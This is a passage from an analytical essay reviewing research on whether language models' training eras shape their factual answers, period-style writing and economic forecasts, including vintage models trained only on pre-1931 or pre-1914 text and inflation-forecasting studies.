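Some models' scores drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on questions about events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions about those three periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first round of pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text.

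Their own results cast some doubt on this explanation. Thirteen models from nine companies have a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers stopped collecting text in the same month. Several of them might have relied on the same public web collection, or the benchmark's questions might get harder at that point. The drops near the end of each model's training data vary much more between models and are probably better evidence.

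### Superseded medical verdicts and "nostalgia bias"

Medicine is a useful test because researchers revise their conclusions while the old ones stay in print. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organization that gathers the evidence on medical treatments and updates many of its reviews. A model must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A subset called MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions for which the verdict changed in a later review. In 2011, for example, reviewers couldn't tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

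The eight models in the test gave the superseded verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers to the 512 questions. Most of the newer verdicts date from before 2023, within the models' training data, so the training cutoff can't be the main reason. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. They searched OLMo 2's public training data for the reviews' titles and found that the earlier ones appeared more often.

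The evidence is weaker than it first appears. A model guessing among the three verdicts would pick the superseded one about a third of the time. "Insufficient evidence" was also the old verdict for 46% of the changed questions but the new verdict for 31%, so a model that cautiously favoured that answer would seem out of date even if it knew neither review. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, one of them by a negligible margin, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better. OLMo 2 is the only model whose training data the researchers could search. Older reviews outnumbered newer ones in that data, yet the model did not favour the old verdicts overall. The models often cited reviews that were many years old in their written explanations, which is more persuasive evidence.

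Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, gave names to the two ways a model can lean in time. Nostalgia bias is relying too heavily on older data, and neophilia bias is putting too much emphasis on what is new. They measured these biases in two ways. For the first, they collected dated texts and calculated how many bits of information a model needs, per character, to predict each one. They then fitted a straight line to the results, taken every two months:

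bits per character = a × i + b

Here i counts the two-month steps and b is the starting level. On text from before a model's release, a positive slope a means that newer text is harder for the model, which they interpret as nostalgia. A negative slope indicates neophilia.

The slope depends heavily on the text. It was upward for BBC news but nearly flat for new Wikipedia pages, which can cover old subjects such as the history of India. Another model, used to classify samples of both, labelled about 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92% of the BBC texts as recent.

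The other measure uses multiple-choice questions of the kind found on forecasting sites, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a certain day. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed in the 20 months before its release with its accuracy on older ones, and counted significantly better results on the older questions as nostalgia bias. About two thirds of the 30 models did better on questions that had closed 60 to 80 months before release, and neophilia was rare.

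However, Zhu and colleagues counted back from each model's release date to make sure that its training data could not include any later events. The most recent 20 months therefore include some months after the training data ended, and the model could not have known the answers to questions about them. This alone would produce some "nostalgia", and differences in difficulty between older and newer questions could add to it. The term also suggests a preference for the past, but both measures only show how well a model handles material of different ages. A model that lacked recent facts would get the same result as one that knew them but relied on older ones.

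### What this explanation predicts

If models only lack or misplace recent information, outdated answers should be most common where facts change quickly or recent text is scarce, and the studies broadly found this. Naming the year should recover facts a model has learned but misplaced, as it did for Llama 2. Supplying relevant documents should fix most of the remaining errors. In the German law test, Prior and colleagues used software to find the date in each question and supply only the provisions in force on that date. The share of correct outcomes rose from 40% to 83% for GPT-5.1, and from 24% to between 83% and 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, depending on the search method. Even then, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning, so outdated knowledge was not the only difficulty.

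None of these studies tested whether two models from different eras make the same forecasts or judgments when given the same date and facts. Their questions were about who held an office, what a review concluded or which law applied, all of which a document could answer. A document can also give today's mortgage rate, but it can't as easily settle whether that rate is high or where it will go next. A model could pass every factual test described here and still predict that rates will return to the level of its training era.

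This explanation also doesn't fully account for misplacement. If a model has learned a newer answer but gives an older one, the most likely cause is that the older answer appeared more often in training. The formative explanation starts from the same imbalance, so both predict outdated answers when a question comes without a date or documents. Further evidence that recent text is scarce in the training data won't decide between them. For example, *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of American inflation were "largely inaccurate and stale". The forecasts might have been stale because the model lacked the latest figures, or because it had them and gave them too little weight.

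## What models trained on a single era believe

The most direct way to test whether a training era shapes a model's expectations is to train a model on text from a chosen era. Several groups have trained such models, called vintage models, from scratch on text written before a certain date. A vintage model has no later knowledge that could affect its answers, and training a second model the same way on different text lets researchers rule out many other causes of a difference between the two.

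In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1931 in books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

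The twin is a good but imperfect control, because its text differs from Talkie's in kind as well as in date. Talkie was trained entirely on text scanned from paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. When Levine and colleagues trained models on raw machine transcriptions of old texts, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff.

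### Surprise at events after 1930

To see how Talkie handles the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each one was to the model. The measure is bits per byte, which for English is nearly the same as the bits per character that Zhu and colleagues used:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes)

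A description's score rises by one bit each time the probability the model assigns to it halves, so less likely descriptions score higher. The average score for each decade rose after 1930, was highest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Levine and colleagues charted only Talkie's scores, so the later descriptions might be harder for any model to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025, with Meta's Llama 3.1 as a modern comparison. Llama's surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries. Talkie's averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it, which makes each character of the later descriptions about 1.4 times less probable. The average for TypewriterLM, the paper's own vintage model with 7 billion parameters and a 1913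 cutoff, rose from 1.24 to 1.60. These increases therefore seem to come from the models' training period.

The rise may have little to do with expectations. A report of the Sputnik launch contains a word that no English newspaper used in 1930, and a model will assign that word a low probability whatever it has learned about space travel. Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measured this effect in models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 by putting older words and post-1918 words into matching sentences. For the largest model, the newer words were about 3.1 bits per byte more surprising than the older ones, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. New vocabulary alone can therefore produce a large jump in surprise. The levelling-off in Talkie's scores also suggests that they don't simply track how much the world had changed since 1930, since it had changed much more by 2010.

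In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in classical Chinese, training small models that shared a design and training schedule but learned from different collections of books. He tested them on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided each model's surprise by that of a modern model. For a small model whose books were meant to end at 1840, this relative surprise was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Adding later court records to the training text lowered the figure to 1.16, and the two models' scores began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

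Here, changing only the training text changed how the model handled particular decades. But Liu thinks the test measures only how much of the record of a given year a model was trained on. If so, a rise in surprise indicates a lack of information, and both explanations predict that rise.

### Asking Talkie about the future

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports Talkie's answers to questions about the future. Talkie predicted that there would be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had had enough of war, but its answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible clashes between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days.

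Each of these answers is a single sample. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a confident yes on the next attempt. Establishing that Talkie believes war is unlikely would require asking many times in many wordings and counting the answers, or comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. The war answer is also an unreliable guide to what was in Talkie's training text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, which got into that text by mistake.

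Talkie's forecast that steamships would cross the Atlantic in ten days in 2026 suggests that it may not be answering from 1930. The fastest liners that year already made the crossing in about five days, so the forecast would be more reasonable from someone living in the middle of the nineteenth century. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie "what year is it?" 100 times, and the median answer was around 1860. The model might name Herbert Hoover as the current American president, or it might name James Buchanan and add that Lincoln would probably succeed him.

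Breen attributes part of this to post-training. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, one of them from 1859. According to Breen, the model has good knowledge of the 1920s before this stage, but the chat version sounds late Victorian. Post-training also changed OLMo 2's stated year. Talkie's answers may therefore mix views from a century of print, so a tester could be wrong to treat them as the outlook of 1930.

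### Families with several cutoffs

A family of models with different cutoffs would allow something closer to the comparison of cohorts. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, introduces Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. According to daily.dev, the cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. These dates suit the test of giving two models the same facts, because the 1929 model's training text should cover the boom but almost none of the Depression, while the 1933 model's should cover both.

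Göttlich and colleagues write that models trained on a single era reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models do when prompted. They give no figures for this and don't compare the attitudes of the five models, so Ranke-4B has a good design but no results on this question yet. The differences between the models' attitudes might also be small, as with current commercial models, because four more years may add little to the training text.

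In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), finance researchers He, Lv and colleagues trained a pair of models for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers that other programs can use, and ChronoGPT generates text. The 1999 models trained on 7 billion tokens of earlier text. Each later model started from the previous year's and continued training on newly published text. ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters and ChronoGPT has 124 million, so each is roughly a hundredth the size of Talkie.

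The purpose was to avoid lookahead bias, the error of crediting a model with foresight about events its training data already described. He and colleagues used the models to predict the next day's stock returns from news headlines between 2008 and 2023, then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the stocks with the best forecasts and betting against those with the worst. Using the ChronoBERT from the year before each prediction gave a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, of 4.80. Llama 3.1, which is more than fifty times larger and whose training data covered most of the period, reached 4.90, a difference that could easily be chance. Models from all years also performed about equally well.

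This result is weak evidence that a model's era hardly matters, because the test could not have detected much of an era effect. A separate equation, fitted to past returns, converted the models' output into forecasts. If an older model read the news in a dated way, the equation could have corrected for it.

In a second paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) removed that equation. They tuned larger versions of ChronoGPT to follow instructions and asked them directly whether each headline was favourable, unfavourable or unclear for the company's stock. This time the match between model and period mattered a little. Using the model from the year before the headlines gave a better ratio than the average model with a fixed year, and the newest model, which had read about the whole period, was not the best throughout.

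He and colleagues attribute this to temporal alignment. The meaning of an expression such as "meme stocks" or "supply-chain disruptions" depends on when it is used, so a model trained on text from the right years should interpret it better. That would be an effect of era on judgment, since the headline is in the prompt and the model only has to interpret it. However, trading profits are very indirect evidence of how a model interprets a phrase.

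The matching model's advantage was smaller after tuning than before, and He and colleagues hypothesize that tuning made the models' eras less distinct. They tuned every model on the same collection of more than 425,000 example exchanges, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 judged answerable with knowledge from before 2000. This kept future facts out of the 1999 model, but it also trained the 2020 model extensively on the language of the 1990s. This hypothesis fits what Breen noticed about Talkie's chat version.

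They also checked for leaks by having the models complete sentences about major events. For a sentence about the world economy in 2008, every model with a cutoff up to 2007 continued with "market", and every model with a later cutoff continued with "crisis". For a sentence about 2020 that should have ended with COVID, most models with earlier cutoffs wrote "Asian flu" or "Spanish flu", the closest match in their training data. That is reasonable for a model with no other information, but the test doesn't show what the models would do if the prompt included a news report about the new disease.

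As with commercial models, era and ability change together. Each model was trained on more text than the one before, and He and colleagues added a new source of high-quality web text to the training data from 2013 onward, which noticeably improved the models' predictions. A difference between the 2010 and 2015 models could therefore come from era or ability.

### Modern models writing as if from the past

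If a model trained on text from every period can adopt the outlook of one of them when asked, its own era can't influence its beliefs very strongly. In early tests, models did this poorly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. The study gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small vintage model of 774 million parameters trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another program, trained to date American prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

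Underwood and colleagues compared the spread of estimated dates for the models' prose with that for the real books, using a divergence score where zero means identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and most of its prose sounded like twenty-first-century writing. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one didn't help (0.350), but the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after the researchers tuned its weights on about 2,000 period passages.

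Expert readers were harder to fool than the text-dating program. They saw four answers to a question, one from a real period book and three from modern models, and correctly identified the real one 56% of the time. In 30% of cases they chose the answer from a version of GPT-4o-mini tuned on about 200 passages, and in 10% they chose GPT-4o's.

Newer models are much better at answering from the perspective of a past period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a history published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist, and the model has to give an answer that fits it. When the models wrote freely, their style was on average 79 years too late for GPT-4o, about 13 for Talkie and 4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that required a passage of period writing, where real period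 answers average 90, GPT-4o scored 26, Talkie 33 and GPT-6 Astra 71. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie scored 23 and GPT-6 Astra 96.

The best modern models still tend to caricature the past. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women they write are too pious. But a model that can imitate writing from 1884 and usually come within four years of that date has clearly learned how periods differ, as the second explanation assumes.

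Underwood and colleagues also scored some models without letting them write anything. They compared the probability a model gave to an authentic period answer with the probabilities it gave to several alternatives, some of them wrong and some too modern. This is where Talkie and its twin can be compared most directly, and Talkie did better in all three categories:

| Share of questions on which the authentic answer was the most probable | Talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
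|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Period writing | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The questions specified the period for both models, yet the twin leaned towards modern answers. This is probably the best evidence from vintage models that a training era can still influence answers when the date is stated. Much of that lean is a matter of style, though. As Underwood and colleagues point out, answers in the first two categories are long enough for their wording to determine how probable they are. The ten-point gap on knowledge and inference should depend less on wording, but Talkie was also trained on far more text about the nineteenth century, so it may just have learned more of the answers.

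A small amount of tuning can shift the date a modern model appears to assume by more than a century. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4.1 to answer with outdated names for bird species. The model then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention, although the tuning had taught it nothing about telegraphs and its training data included vast amounts of later text. The old names apparently served as a clue to the period, which then shaped the model's other answers.

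This favours the view that models misjudge which era they are in, because GPT-4.1 could evidently express a nineteenth-century outlook as well as its modern one. It also makes vintage models harder to interpret. If a few old words can trigger old assumptions, the style of a question or of the post-training examples could change which beliefs a model expresses.

### Leaks, weak models and the problem of style

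Text from after the cutoff gets into vintage models when library catalogues give wrong dates or editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier version of Talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the released version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a series of American government reports on mineral resources. The catalogue dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. Göttlich wrote on Hacker News (2025) that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and assumes the latest date when several are possible.

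Measured leakage is low. When Luo and colleagues asked Talkie about events after 1930, fewer than 1% of its answers showed real knowledge of them. But Talkie gave the right year and another correct detail for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM did so for only 6.2%. Models that recall so little from before their cutoff could also have been trained on a lot of later text without it showing in their answers. Liu found several books from after 1840 in his training collection that none of his tests on the model had detected.

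Leaked attitudes are a more serious problem for a study of beliefs than leaked facts. A tester can check for leaked facts by asking who was president in 1936, but social values from after the cutoff are difficult to detect, as Luo and colleagues note. Post-training is an obvious way for those values to enter a model. Anthropic's Claude graded Talkie's replies as it learned to follow instructions, and later training used conversations between the two models. Levine and colleagues accept that this gave Talkie some modern habits (an earlier version answered in lists after the process). A moderate-sounding opinion from Talkie could therefore reflect Claude's attitudes as much as those of the 1920s.

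A weak model's mistakes can also look like effects of its training era. All ten of the tuned ChronoGPT models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 presidential election, although the five models before them had correctly named Barack Obama. The later models were wrong because they were bad at the question, not because they treated the Bush years as the present.

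Style can change results even on questions unrelated to history. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to an everyday scene, such as cooking or fishing, and had Claude rewrite the scenes in old-fashioned prose. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. On a test about marriage or empire, a similar shift caused by style could easily be mistaken for a difference in outlook.

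Human judges can't fully solve this problem. When Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether individual passages were plausible for 1914, the experts agreed only moderately and found the task hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of the time would have been. Yakura and colleagues stress that even an answer in perfect period style wouldn't show what most people then thought, because a vintage model learns only from texts that people published and libraries kept. Their own experiment instead measured players' views of the past. They had 240 people guess how a model would judge morally contested situations, and those who played with Talkie were afterward less inclined than those who played with GPT-5.5 to think the past was more moral.

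A numerical forecast would avoid much of the trouble with style. Talkie and its twin could each forecast inflation from the same plain account of prices and wages in 1955, written in words both models know. Luo and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, putting "future" events in a vintage model's prompt to see how it reacts. Talkie may not be strong enough for a fair trial, though. Yakura and colleagues kept participants' conversations with it short, partly because it struggles to stay coherent in long ones.

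## Whether forecasts lean towards the training period

Talkie may be too weak for a fair test of numerical forecasts, but commercial models are not. Researchers have asked them to predict inflation, share prices and the results of experiments that were unpublished when their training data ended. If a forecast is close to the training-era average, an anchored prior is an obvious possible explanation. But the model may also lack the latest figures, or it may be predicting that an unusual rate will return to its long-run mean.

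### Telling anchoring from ordinary reversion

Stevanović describes inflation forecasts with a formula that helps to separate these possibilities. With time measured in years, it is:

forecast for h years ahead = μ + φ^h × (x − μ)

In this formula, x is the latest rate and μ (mu) is the rate the forecaster considers normal in the long run. The persistence φ (phi) is the share of today's gap from normal that remains a year later. If inflation is 7%, μ is 2% and φ is 0.6, the forecast for next year is 5%. This drop is ordinary reversion as long as the historical record supports those values of μ and φ. A model that lacks recent data has the wrong x, while a model with an anchored prior has the right x but takes μ or φ from its training era, even where the full record supports different values.

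A single forecast can't show which of these has happened, but two can reveal much more. Suppose a tester prompts the same model again with a current rate of 3%, and it forecasts 2.6%. The forecast fell by 2.4 points when the current rate fell by 4, so φ is 0.6, and the only μ that fits both forecasts is 2%. Another model, trained mostly on text from years of high inflation, might forecast 5.8% and 3.4% from the same two prompts. Its φ is also 0.6, but its μ is 4%. (All these figures are invented.) If both models were also given the same full history of inflation, neither missing data nor ordinary reversion would easily explain the difference in μ.

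*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) measures persistence in a similar way. It shows a model 40 values from an artificial series, asks it to forecast later values, and compares the persistence implied by the forecasts with the true persistence of the series. Because the series is artificial, the training text contains no history of it. The method can therefore show whether a model's forecasts overstate or understate persistence in general, but not what rate of inflation the model treats as normal.

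### British households and an unfamiliar surge

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Bank of England economists Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on British inflation, which peaked about a year after the model's training data ended in September 2021. They gave the model the age, income, housing and other details of roughly 3,800 people who had answered the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey in February 2023, and asked it to answer as each person. It chose from a list of ranges how much prices had changed over the past twelve months, and then how much they would change in later years.

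When the prompt gave no information about prices, the model estimated current inflation at about 2.7% on average. Official inflation had averaged 2.6% from January 1989 to September 2021. The economists then added four recent price increases to each prompt: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants, 88% for energy and about 5% for everything else. The model's average estimate rose to 9.4%, compared with the official rate of 9.2% and the real respondents' estimate of about 8.6%.

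Four numbers moved the answer by almost 7 points, which seems to clearly support the view that models only lack information. But the 2.7% is hard to interpret because the sample prompt in the paper gives no date, so the model may have been describing 2021 rather than making a bad guess about 2023. When the economists asked it directly about past figures, it correctly recalled a rate of 0.7% for February 2021 and gave a slightly wrong 2.0% for July. Its 2.7% is closer to the long-run average than to either figure, which might mean that it gives a typical rate when it has no other information. The match with the average is partly luck, though, because the 2.7% comes from a setting that makes the model's choice of words very random. With the randomness turned off, the answer was 3.2%.

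The 9.4% should also be interpreted with caution. Anesti and colleagues chose the randomness setting because it brought the model's answers closest to those of real households in an earlier survey, from November 2022. With no randomness, the answer for February 2023 was 10.8%. A person could also work out a good answer from the prompt alone, because weighting the four figures by their shares of household spending gives about 9.9%. The model instead reacted to food and restaurant prices about four times as strongly as their share of spending justified, and to energy prices about three and a half times as strongly. It got close to the official rate partly because it gave too little weight to everything else.

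The answers about later years are a better test of anchoring, because no figure in the prompt supplies them:

| Average annual inflation | GPT-3.5 without price data | GPT-3.5 with price data | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| In one year | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| In two years | 3.5% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| In five years | 3.3% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

Given the price data, GPT-3.5 forecast inflation above 5% even five years later, well above what the public expected. Its one-year forecast was also too high, as official inflation had fallen to 3.8% by February 2024. A model anchored to decades of low inflation should have forecast a quick return to 2% or 3%, so on this evidence GPT-3.5 gave its training era too little weight.

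Ordinary reversion doesn't describe these answers well either. The price data raised the model's estimate of current inflation by 6.7 points and its one-year forecast by 2.6 points, so about 39% of the effect remained after the first year. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 1 point after two years and almost nothing after five, but it was 2.1 points at both horizons. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent picture of how inflation works, which seems right. Such a model may not have a stable idea of normal inflation for its training era to shape.

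### Why later releases gave higher answers

Anesti and colleagues also gave the survey, without the price data, to several later OpenAI models, using 200 of the respondents and nine orderings of the answers. The inflation rate in the models' answers rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released. Models with later cutoffs had been trained on text about the surge, which explains some of the rise. But the rise also appeared among models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021. Models released in early 2023 seemed unaffected.

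The economists suspect post-training, because people write its example conversations and rate the model's replies in the months before a release. In 2023, British and American raters had just lived through the sharpest price rises in decades. If a model wrote that prices were growing by about 2% a year, a rater might well have marked the reply down. Enough ratings like that would make high figures more probable, even if the training data included no articles from 2022. Developers also keep adjusting a model after its first release, so newer attitudes have more chances to influence it.

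Nobody outside OpenAI can check this account against the training data. The stated cutoff might also be wrong for some releases, or newer models might be better at imitating survey respondents, who were reporting high inflation at the time. If post-training is the cause, most of a model's facts come from before the cutoff, while some of its sense of the present comes from the people who tuned it later, and the two can conflict. Anesti and colleagues warn that this could bias later models upwards, since British inflation fell quickly after the peak.

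An anchored prior could plausibly form this way, but the comparison can't show that one did, because the models had no price data and had to base their forecasts on something else. A useful follow-up would give every release the same recent figures. If the 3-point trend disappeared, the models had only been making up for the missing data. If the later releases still gave higher forecasts, the period of their post-training would be a likely cause.

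### Real and simulated tests of foresight

Economists trust a forecasting method more when it passes an out-of-sample test, which means it works on data that wasn't used to build it. For a language model, a real out-of-sample test means asking before the outcome exists, as forecasting contests do. A simulated one means asking afterwards and telling the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. The Bank of England study falls between the two, because the February 2023 figures existed when the economists ran the test, but the model's training data ended earlier. The test therefore depends on the stated cutoff being accurate.

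Alam and colleagues ran both kinds of test in their ChatMacro study at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to estimate American consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. In October 2025 they asked it the same question as of dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to use no information from after each date. They took April 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, although OpenAI has also given December 2023.

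They compared the answers for the current month with estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The error in the table is the average squared difference from the official rate, in percentage points. "Wrong direction" is the share of months in which a forecaster mistook a rise in inflation for a fall, or the reverse.

| Period | Type of test | GPT-4 Turbo error | Cleveland Fed error | GPT-4 Turbo wrong direction | Cleveland Fed wrong direction |
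|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 – Apr 2023 | Simulated, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 – Apr 2024 | Simulated, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 – Jun 2025 | Real | 0.080 | 0.011 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's in the first period, 12.8 times in the second and 7.3 times in the real test. Its own error was lowest in the real test, at 0.080, only because inflation barely moved in those months. That corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.28 points, compared with about 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed. The forecasts were not far off, but they were little use for predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

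Memory probably explains much of the good result before the cutoff. When Alam and colleagues asked for a forecast as of May 2021, 17.5% of the answers put inflation a year later at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the true figure was 8.53%. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. In an example from *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 was told to forecast interest rates without using anything from after November 2005, and it listed the collapse of Lehman Brothers among the events it could not consider.

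*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) had a model predict companies' investment from transcripts. Its forecasts still had some value after the training cutoff, but they lost the part of their accuracy that came from remembered outcomes. Simulated forecasts of events before the cutoff are therefore a poor way to look for an era effect. For example, a model that would have leaned towards 2% inflation in 2021 won't show that lean if it remembers the 8.5% that followed.

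Alam and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's real forecasts "stale", meaning that they hardly responded to inflation. The first forecast started at 2.9% for May 2024 and fell gradually to 2.3% by May 2025. Later forecasts started near the same level and followed almost parallel paths, regardless of how inflation had changed in the meantime. Before the cutoff, the model's simulated forecasts had risen when inflation was low and fallen when it was high, consistent with ordinary reversion to the mean.

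Missing data explains the "stale" forecasts much better than an anchored prior does, because the model had no internet access and only the date and time changed from one hourly prompt to the next. Stevanović explains that the Cleveland Fed's estimates, by contrast, use daily oil prices, weekly petrol prices and the latest monthly price data. An economist who had seen no new data since 2023 would also have produced much the same forecast every month. Even the starting level may not reflect the training era, because the prompt illustrated the answer format with "Jan2024: 3.2%", and Alam and colleagues can't rule out that the model took this as information. Including the latest official rate in each prompt would have been a simple check. They did try adding search results, which made the forecasts move more but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

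Both inflation studies used models from 2023, which are old as of December 2026. The models' mistakes, especially GPT-3.5's confused long-term forecasts, may be weak evidence of how current models forecast.

### What newer models do with current figures

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested four models from 2025 that could search the web. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the models estimated sixteen American economic indicators every hour until each figure came out. The scoring gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices most, and a score of zero means matching the consensus of professional economists. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring 0.004, and the other three models did somewhat worse.

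Two consumer price indexes and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the professionals. A prior anchored in the training period could cause this, but GPT-5's behaviour doesn't suggest one. Its estimate of inflation for March 2026 stayed at about 2.7% until April 8, then jumped to about 3% within hours. That day, a government report showed falling petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning of higher inflation. A prior would also have little influence in this test, because the month being estimated is over or nearly over and much of the evidence is already public. The comparison with ChatMacro mostly suggests that missing data was a large part of GPT-4 Turbo's problem, though GPT-5 is also a much better model.

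*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thirteen models could predict what American households would do or expect, such as how much they would spend, whether they would find work and how much inflation they expected. Each prompt included the household's earlier answers and the last four quarters of economic growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, together with five-year averages. If the models relied heavily on their training era, their predictions should have become worse after the cutoff. *HouseholdBench* found no general drop in accuracy on data released after February 16, 2026.

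That result favours the missing-information explanation, but only a few months of data came after the date, and conditions may not have changed enough to show whether the models were relying on outdated assumptions about what is normal. The date also falls before the April 2026 training cutoff of one of the models, GPT-6 Astra.

The models made consistent errors that have no obvious connection with any period. Huang and colleagues asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%, but three leading models predicted between 30% and 40%. In another task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the same models predicted this for at least 94% of them. The models seem to choose the most common outcome too often. In a study of inflation, this tendency could easily be mistaken for an effect of the training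 era, because low inflation was the most common outcome for decades.

Models can also follow recent figures too closely. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the start of a series and asked for a range of possible future values. One set of series contained unlabeled house prices from 19 American metropolitan areas up to December 2005, and the models had to forecast three years ahead, into the crash. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks made worse forecasts (the rank correlation across 30 models was −0.67). They raised the top of their range to match the accelerating growth but left the bottom about where weaker models put it. The same happened with twelve episodes of hyperinflation. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, the more capable models did better.

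Telling the models that the numbers were house prices removed the pattern, although a model that recognizes American house prices may also have memorized the crash. Labels made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s prices in Brazil, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

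*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found a milder version of this with shares. A model given a company's recent monthly returns predicted that good returns would continue. Neither study supports the idea that models pull every forecast back towards the averages of their training era. The evidence is limited, though, because unlabelled numbers give a model no cue to use what it learned about normal house prices or inflation. A test with labels and a moderate change, such as inflation rising from 2% to 5%, would be more likely to reveal any such pull.

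### Forecasts of experimental results

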